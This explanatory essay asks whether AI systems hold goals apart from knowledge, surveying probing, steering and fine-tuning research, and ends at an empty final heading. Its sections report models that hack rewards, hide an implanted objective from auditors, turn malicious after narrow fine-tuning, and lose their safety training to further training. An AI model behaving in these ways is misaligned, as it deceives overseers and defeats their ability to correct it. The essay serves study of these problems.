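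Her examples show that designers cannot identify a system's goals just by knowing which part was supposed to contain them. But they are mostly thought experiments about systems with far more computing power than any real one, so they don't show how often a program would take over the search in practice. They also don't show that goals and knowledge have to be fused, because the program that takes over could itself have a list of beliefs and a separate goal.

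In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to answer this worry for Scientist AI. To cause the kind of disaster they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many related answers. The training never rewards this pattern, and they argue it is rare among the predictors training might produce. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

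The argument depends largely on the claim that such patterns are rare. If a predictor had to make 50 unrelated mistakes, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of making them all would be one in 10⁵⁰. But a single hidden goal could produce all 50 at once. The argument is therefore only as strong as the reasons for thinking that training won't produce such a goal. One of the better reasons available is that the predictor isn't rewarded for its effects on the real world.

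### Who can change the goal?

If engineers can easily replace a system's goal, so can anyone else with the same access. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers on Scientist AI. In 2025, they noted that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. The 2026 paper says its guarantees do not prevent this use. The scaffold could refuse dangerous questions, but whoever runs it can change the threshold for refusing. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and controls on the whole system, while the 2025 proposal also calls for laws and international treaties.

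A company that runs an AI on its own computers can control who has access to it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the network and train it further. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but others can often remove this safety training without the model losing much of its knowledge.

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues presented a method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that exposes a model to simulated tampering during training. They reported that the model's safeguards could survive hundreds of steps of further training by an attacker. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail, and warned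 that such safeguards can easily seem more durable than they are.

These researchers were trying to create a limited form of inseparability, so that nobody could remove a safeguard and still have a useful model. If they succeeded completely, developers would also be unable to correct a badly designed safeguard. Developers could keep an unprotected copy to work from, but then the system's safety would again depend on who had access to it.

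Leaving out dangerous knowledge has worked better so far than trying to lock in a refusal to use it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues describe removing texts related to biological threats from a language model's pretraining data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt.

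## Do trained networks hold goals and knowledge in different places?

A classical planner's files have labels, so an engineer knows which one holds the goal. A trained network contains millions or billions of numbers, and nobody decided in advance what each would represent. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find its goals and knowledge.

### Probing and steering

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, called activations, and calculates a new list from it. To learn whether the activations contain a certain fact, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the activations. For example, they might record a game-playing network's activations in thousands of positions, label each position by whether a door was open, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe then gives the right answer for the remaining positions,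 the activations carry information about the door.

The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the network's activity lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the door being open.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the network's input.

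*Steering* tests whether the activity affects the network's behaviour. Researchers change the activations while the network is running, often by adding a fixed list of numbers, and watch what it does. If a change in one direction has the predicted effect and a random change of the same size does not, the activity affects the behaviour. But steering doesn't show what the activity represents. If a change made Clara's program take its umbrella, it might have raised the program's estimate of the chance of rain or the value it placed on staying dry. A failed test also proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

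The best direction for reading a quantity can be a bad direction for changing it. Suppose a heater has a target of 20 degrees and a temperature reading of 17. One register stores their sum, 37, and another stores the temperature reading, 17. A probe can find the target by subtracting the second register from the first. To raise the target to 22 without changing the temperature reading, a technician should add 2 to the first register only. If she pushes along the probe's direction, adding 1 to the first register and taking 1 from the second, the registers hold 38 and 16. The target is now 22, but the temperature reading is a degree too low.

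*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. The direction a probe uses was between about 63 and 76 degrees away from the difference between a model's average activity in two conditions, and the probe's direction steered the models only weakly.

### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained network. It studied a small network, with 3.5 million parameters, that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Predictions of where it would go, based on three distances in the maze, were correct 82% of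 the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been correct 71% of the time.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, whose layout roughly matches the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was, and replaced their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. They then looked at the network's most likely move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divided. The replacement changed that move in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

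They also set just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. In small mazes without cheese, its average chance of taking each step towards the chosen square was about 65%, or 70% when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese there worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but a channel that marks where the cheese is could equally represent a belief. A network whose goal was always cheese would also go to the wrong place if an edit made it register cheese there. The "cheese vector", the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, has the same ambiguity. Subtracting it made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and the network often behaved as if it had not detected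 any.

An edit that changed only the goal would leave the network registering the cheese in its true place but send it somewhere else. Mini and colleagues came closer to this with a "top-right vector", which drew the network to the corner when added. But they made the vector by comparing a maze with an altered version whose corner was higher up, so it may have changed where the network registered the corner. As with the thermostat's metal strip, the edit can be described as changing either the goal or the knowledge. The experiment shows that researchers can find and edit a record of where the target is, but not that the network stores its goal apart from its knowledge.

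### Plans in a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck against a wall. The network played well even though its designers had not given it a world model or a planning procedure.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed a plan, with connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The plans improved when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting. In some levels, the network appeared to start with a short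 route, detect that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then used the probes' directions to steer the network in 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. The table shows how often steering made it solve the level by the long one.

| Layer | Player takes long route | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
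|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the network still solved the level. In the successful attempts, they therefore changed an intermediate goal independently, altering how the network reached its final goal but not the final goal itself.

The plans also resemble Millikan's example of an intention to fly to Rome. The probes decoded them as forecasts of what the network would do, and steering showed that the same activity guides what it does. So a trained network can contain states that both describe its future actions and direct them. But like the traveller's intention, the plan may come from beliefs and a goal that the network holds separately. The experiment doesn't show where, if anywhere, the network holds the final aim of getting boxes onto targets.

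### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of a grid that showed the walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

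The model chose a best move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key affected the model's choices. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in grids with a key were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

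To test how the model represented the grid, they recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, and trained a probe to predict from them what was in each square. A probe with one hidden layer correctly identified roughly 70% of squares overall and 76% in 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe identified only 39%. The decoded map usually marked the correct squares for the agent and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares too, and it showed walls imprecisely. Even in the largest grids, the probe's best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

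A move that is wrong in the real grid may still be sensible if the model has a mistaken picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which they take as evidence that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

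This probably overstates how much the map explains. In an open grid, about half of all moves bring the agent closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would look right on a slightly wrong map. The share was 88% in grids with few walls but only 37% in mazes, where moves are less likely to look right by chance. At every grid size, the moves also fitted the real grid at least as well as they fitted the map, so the model seems to have used information that the probe missed. The map explained more moves than the real grid did when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this probably also left fewer moves that could count as wrong.

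Arghal and colleagues could also read some of the model's plans. A probe that predicted the next ten moves all at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Other probes estimated the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps. Although reasoning made the next move easier to read, it reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from about 75% to 60%.

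Steering the model through its activations was much harder than reading information from them. The researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids with the agent or the goal in different places and different best moves, then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, either at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the answer. The model seems to spread the information over many layers.

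These results partly support identifiability, because an observer can read roughly where the model locates the goal square. But that location is a fact about the grid, and a model told to avoid the square marked G would also need to know it. The researchers always asked the model to reach G. To find the goal itself, a probe would have to distinguish an instruction to reach G from an instruction to avoid it on the same grid.

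### Beliefs and values in the same model

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later looked for both knowledge and goals in GPT-OSS-20B. They had the model fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid, and examined 3,194 of its moves. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. To estimate its values, they scored each situation with a weighted sum of the model's average activations there, choosing the weights that best explained its moves.

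Okcu and colleagues then used the decoded beliefs to calculate how much less each move was worth than the best move. If the best move was worth 3 and the model's move 2.5, the loss was 0.5. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, even though the model's position became harder to read. They conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

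At least part of the fall could have a less interesting explanation. When the decoded belief spreads over many positions, the expected values of the four moves tend to become more alike, so any move loses less. The estimated values also predicted moves poorly. In unfamiliar situations, they predicted 45% of moves after reasoning and only 29% before it, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers fitted these values to the model's choices, whereas they read the model's position and the door from the network independently.

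Other results show a gap between what the model represents and what it does. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. In the decisions the researchers examined, it changed its preferred move 682 times while reasoning, but the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases. But a preferred move is not a goal, and people also change their route without changing their map or destination.

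Okcu and colleagues had little success steering a model through its activations. A probe of activations late in the model's reasoning could predict quite well how decided it was. But pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) worked in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second choice was correct worked far better. This always changed the model's choice when it gave its eventual move less than a 70% chance, and changed it 62.5% of the time when that chance was 95% or above.

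### Character traits and preferences

Researchers have had more success steering broad tendencies than a goal as narrow as choosing a square in a grid. In 2025, a team at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a language model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on two other companies' models. Researchers write five pairs of instructions, with one in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and ask the model 20 questions under each instruction. They average the activations over the answers in each condition, then subtract the "discouraging" average from the "encouraging" one. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

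Izawa and colleagues steered the models along six such vectors and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For five of the traits, scores fell by no more than 0.5%. This looks like good evidence that a model's character can change independently of its knowledge. Scores fell by more for the sixth trait, the tendency to make things up, which is the one most closely connected with how a model uses its knowledge.

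However, the scores also stayed steady when the steering was so strong that the models no longer wrote coherently. A multiple-choice test can show that a model still recognises the right answer without showing that it can still use what it knows. Izawa and colleagues reduced this loss of coherence by steering only three attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) in a single layer of each model. This is the best evidence here for separate storage, but it concerns manner more than goals, since a model may tell jokes or write in a flat tone while pursuing the same aim.

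The tendency to pursue goals at all may be harder to isolate. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models, including nine that matter when a model acts as an agent, such as being goal-oriented. Both models already showed all nine strongly, and adding steering vectors raised the scores by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. The researchers suggest that these traits are part of how the models normally work, not separate dimensions of style. But the scores had little room to rise, and the researchers didn't try subtracting the vectors, which would have been a better test of whether goal-directedness could be removed.

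*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality instructions in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors.

A vector for preferences comes closer to a goal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers offered a model two tasks, added the vector to its activity on one task's description and subtracted it on the other's. This controlled which task the model chose, about as strongly when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction had no effect. The vector may have changed the model's goals, or it may have led the model to believe the harmful task was harmless. To tell which, researchers would have to check the model's beliefs about both tasks while applying the vector.

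### Why a readable direction is not a separate store

A network might store its goal and its knowledge together even if researchers found a separate direction for each. The heater described earlier kept the sum of its target and its reading in one register and their difference in the other. One linear probe could recover the target from those registers, and another could recover the room's temperature. The two directions are at right angles, but each register mixes both quantities.

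A reliable probe is therefore evidence for identifiability, and successful steering is evidence for independent change if the researchers also check that the network's knowledge stays the same. To establish separate storage, researchers would have to show that one part of the network holds the goal but not the knowledge, and that no other part holds the goal. The maze network did not meet the last requirement even for its record of the cheese, which it stored in more than one place.

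Finding a small, specialised part of a network also doesn't show that its goals are separate from its knowledge. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that a small share of a language model's neurons predict the value of its current state, such as whether it is on course for a correct answer. Like MuZero's values, such a prediction mixes goal and knowledge, however few neurons make it.

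We also can't tell from a network's accurate predictions whether it has a separate place for beliefs. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief slot from their network for predicting pedestrians, it predicted destinations almost as well as before. But users could no longer use it to predict where a pedestrian would go if the pedestrian believed a particular place was closed.

Independent content is even harder to test with these methods. Researchers must label examples to train a probe, so they look for things they can already describe, such as cheese, boxes and walls. If a network's goal used categories with no human equivalent, a probe for a similar human concept might work well on familiar examples but fail on new ones, and researchers could not predict the failure from its early success.

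## Does changing what a language model knows change what it pursues?

Researchers can change what a language model learns and see what else changes. Developers usually train these models in two stages. Pretraining teaches a network to continue an enormous amount of text, and fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. This suggests a simple view, that pretraining supplies the model's knowledge and fine-tuning supplies its goals. People can easily remove a model's safety training while keeping most of its knowledge, which fits this view. If it is right, developers could teach a model new facts without changing its goals, and could correct its goals without making it less knowledgeable.

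### Combining the stages of two models

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested the picture by combining the pretraining of a large model with the fine-tuning of a small one. They called the method emulated fine-tuning. It needs no extra training, only arithmetic on the probabilities that three models give to the next word:

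combined score = large pretrained × (small fine-tuned ÷ small pretrained)

The ratio in brackets records how fine-tuning changed the small model. Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With made-up numbers, and with the scores rescaled to add up to 100%, we might get:

| Answer | Small pretrained | Small fine-tuned | Ratio | Large pretrained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
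| Paris | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 45% | 85% |
| Beijing | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 5% | 9% |
| 1955 | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | 50% | 6% |

The small fine-tuned model has learned to answer the question with a place, but not which place. The large pretrained model has learned which city is correct, but it is as likely to answer with the year. Combining the two models gives the right answer.

Mitchell and colleagues tried this on three families of models, Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Large pretraining with small fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy gained by switching from the small fine-tuned model to the large one. The opposite combination mostly made answers more helpful. The researchers could also adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training by mixing the ratios from two small models, one fine-tuned for each.

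The formula alone is not evidence that goals can be separated from knowledge, because any fine-tuned model equals its pretrained version multiplied by some ratio, just as any policy can be split into some planner and some reward. The evidence is that a ratio taken from one model works on another. But helpfulness is a poor measure of a goal, because GPT-4 scored it by estimating how likely a critical user was to be satisfied, which depends on a model's skill as well as its goal.

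In a later experiment, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a pretrained Gemma model on documents about a set of rules, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to the public fine-tuned version. After some further training on a task, the combined model followed the rules more often than a similar model without the documents, with a gain of 34%. So the results of separate training stages can be added together. But this doesn't fit easily with the simple picture in which documents supply only knowledge, because training on them also changed what the model did.

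### From facts to aims

Researchers often teach a model facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means generating thousands of articles, lecture notes and stories that take the facts for granted and training the model to continue them. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues used this method on pretrained models at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering the tests that check a program.

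One set of documents described a world in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, always hacks its reward when it can, and the other described one in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of hacking. Hu and colleagues then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cut corners, and checked whether their private reasoning mentioned maximising reward.

| Model and measure | Before the documents | "Claude always hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
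|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, hacked | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoned about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, hacked | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoned about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents about hacking did not increase it in the second-largest model, and the researchers don't know why. Realistic fine-tuning afterwards removed almost all of the worst behaviour, and what remained was much weaker. But in another experiment, models that had shown little focus on reward after fine-tuning were trained on tasks that rewarded both hacking and honest solutions. Those previously trained on documents saying that Claude always hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had affected how the models learned from later training, even though their effect on behaviour had been hard to see.

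These models may not have acquired a new final goal. Some of the documents said that Claude aims to maximise reward, while others said that Anthropic's training tasks are easy to cheat. A model that already cared somewhat about its score would cheat more after learning that the tasks were easy to cheat, even if its goals stayed the same. Because the models read both kinds of claim, the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

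A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate (*Diff Mining*, 2026). They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. In an open copy of the experiment built on Llama 3.3 70B, the model admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time in a simple audit, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of four human teams found the original model's hidden objective.

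This objective came both from the documents and from the researchers training the model to act on them. The documents mainly taught the model what reward models rate highly. If an engineer convinced it that reward models give chocolate low ratings, it would presumably leave the chocolate out and keep seeking high ratings. Similarly, AIXI's apparent goal of a tidy room was a belief about where rewards come from.

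### Reading about good and bad AI

Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI systems, much of it about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models to see whether such text affects behaviour. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

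Each model was told that it was an AI assistant and then chose between two actions in thousands of situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI | Questions matched to the documents | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

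The documents about good behaviour had a large effect even on the textbook questions, which the researchers had not used when writing the documents. Some of this effect remained after fine-tuning. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on these documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 points, which suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its other knowledge changes little.

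The evidence for the opposite effect is weaker. Training on text about bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions, and after fine-tuning, the model trained on it behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial failure to replicate these results. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some 230,000 of the same documents after pretraining, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the version trained on documents about good behaviour still did best and the version trained on documents about bad behaviour still did worst, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests of conversation, these two versions did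 about equally well, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither set of documents. The three did not clearly differ on tests of longer tasks with tools.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the subject of good AI behaviour more prominent to the model. If so, the model may have learned what questions about AI safety are meant to test without adopting the behaviour the documents described. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's model was more capable, received the documents only after pretraining, and had no safety training.

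Training a model on facts that have nothing to do with AI can still change how it behaves. In late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a taste for Wagner. The model took on his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

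*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a related experiment that used prompts instead of fine-tuning. The researchers gave models biographical facts about 15 people and measured how far the models' internal signals shifted towards each person's views. In one set of measurements, facts about other people on the list had about three quarters of the effect of facts about the right person, and neutral encyclopedia facts had a little over a third, so much of the shift came from reading biography in general. In another set, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

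### Knowing the rules and breaking them

Facts seem to influence a model's aims most when its later training leaves those aims open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about.

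Baines and colleagues tested how robust such effects are, using models that acted as dispatchers choosing ships for a trading run. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In later tests where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time.

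Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. Yet the first model fully retained its knowledge of the charter's rules and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. When they used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the profitable ship.

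This is good evidence that a language model's conduct can change while its knowledge of the relevant rules stays the same, and it shows that a model's description of its values can be a poor predictor of what it will do. The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. Models followed these rules much less reliably, even when the fine-tuning clearly favoured the charter. Reading about these rules raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Google DeepMind likewise found chat examples effective when it used both documents and examples to give Gemini 3 Flash new traits.

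In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use a belief to protect a model from the side effects of later training. Earlier work had found that models that learn to hack their rewards can also start to deceive people and help with harmful plans. This might not happen if a model believed that reward hacking was acceptable, so they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own hacks.

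Jose and Stastny then trained the model on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. After learning to hack, models that had read the documents misbehaved more than models that had not. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break.

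Jose and Stastny had more success in creating a new link. They trained the same model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. When that model learned to hack, it judged actions by their consequences more often on a separate test of moral reasoning. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can add an association but may not replace one that pretraining has already established. They used one model and one training environment, so this distinction may not hold in others.

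A failure like this might also mean that the model never really believed the documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that documents sometimes fail to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that documents work better when they agree with each other and state the false fact directly, and that how realistic they look matters less. By the usual tests, Jose and Stastny's model did believe that hacking was acceptable, but the belief it expressed was not the one that determined how it learned from hacking.

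### From narrow conduct to everything else

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. If fine-tuning supplied only aims, training the model to do one bad thing should have given it only one bad aim.

Other researchers have reproduced this effect many times. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after several kinds of training, including in models with no safety training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes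 Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards.

Training a model on the same acts can affect it differently depending on what it is told about them. In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), researchers used a technique called *inoculation prompting*, adding one line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. One attempt to replicate this found no measurable benefit in the models tested. Jose and Stastny did find a benefit, as their models that learned to hack with such a prompt scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

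Other traits can spread through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student often came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model, and that other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

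Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers therefore seem to pass on the preference only to a network with similar weights, rather than containing a message that any reader could work out. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If the paper is right, subliminal learning is better evidence about how people train these models than about how the models store their preferences.

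### Shared storage or a change of character?

One explanation for all these side effects is that a language model stores its goals and facts in the same weights, so training on either disturbs the other. Subliminal learning fits this well, because the lists of numbers contain no references to animals. Further evidence comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which found that training only a model's later layers on unsafe behaviour in one domain led to less of that behaviour in other domains, even when the model had learned the narrow behaviour well. How far a trait spreads can therefore depend on which layers are trained.

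But if changing a model's knowledge also changes its goals, that doesn't prove the two are stored together. Suppose a heater keeps its target, 20, and its temperature reading, 17, in separate registers but displays only their sum, 37. A trainer who can correct only the display wants it to show 39, and the training method splits the correction equally between the registers. The target becomes 21 and the reading 18, so training has changed both the goal and the knowledge even though the heater stores them separately.

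The other explanation is that the model infers which character it should play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah described this as the *persona selection model* in February 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of authors and characters in its training text. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant. Training on such code therefore makes the model more like that character, who would also give malicious answers to other questions.

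This explanation accounts for inoculation prompting better than shared storage does. A programmer who cheats because the instructions allow it is not showing bad character, so training on that cheating should do less to make the model act like a villain. The added instruction might also change which weights the training alters, but shared storage gives no particular reason to expect that changing what the cheating implies about the programmer would help so much.

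Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside models. Wang and colleagues identified activity patterns, or features, associated with misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open-weight models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned badly behaved ones almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. As with persona vectors, though, steering a model's character does not show whether the character's goals are separate from its beliefs.

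A model that takes on a new character doesn't seem to lose the old one. Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred harmless examples to restore good behaviour after emergent misalignment. In the experiment with financial advice, researchers took a steering vector for honesty from the well-behaved model and added it to the misaligned one. The misaligned model's score on an honesty test had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The network evidently still had a usable representation of honesty. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* partly disputes this, proposing that narrow training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, the training would damage some of the model's knowledge too.

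The persona explanation has other difficulties. It does not easily account for subliminal learning. Vetter and colleagues found that training texts with a relevant meaning do not always produce misalignment, because the structure and phrasing of the answers also matter. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will explain everything the model does. If its statements about reward hacking had determined its character, Jose and Stastny's model should have been safe. A defender could answer that the model relied on older associations from pretraining, but would then need an independent way to find out which associations a model uses.

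The evidence favours the persona explanation for emergent misalignment and something closer to shared weights for subliminal learning. Both mechanisms can operate at once, since a model has to store its choice of character somewhere in its weights. If a model infers its goals from facts about itself, as the persona explanation holds, some new facts will change its goals even if it stores facts and goals separately. An engineer could prevent this by controlling what the facts imply about the model. If shared weights are the cause, even irrelevant facts could change the model's goals, and the engineer would have to control which weights the training alters.

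### An experiment to tell them apart

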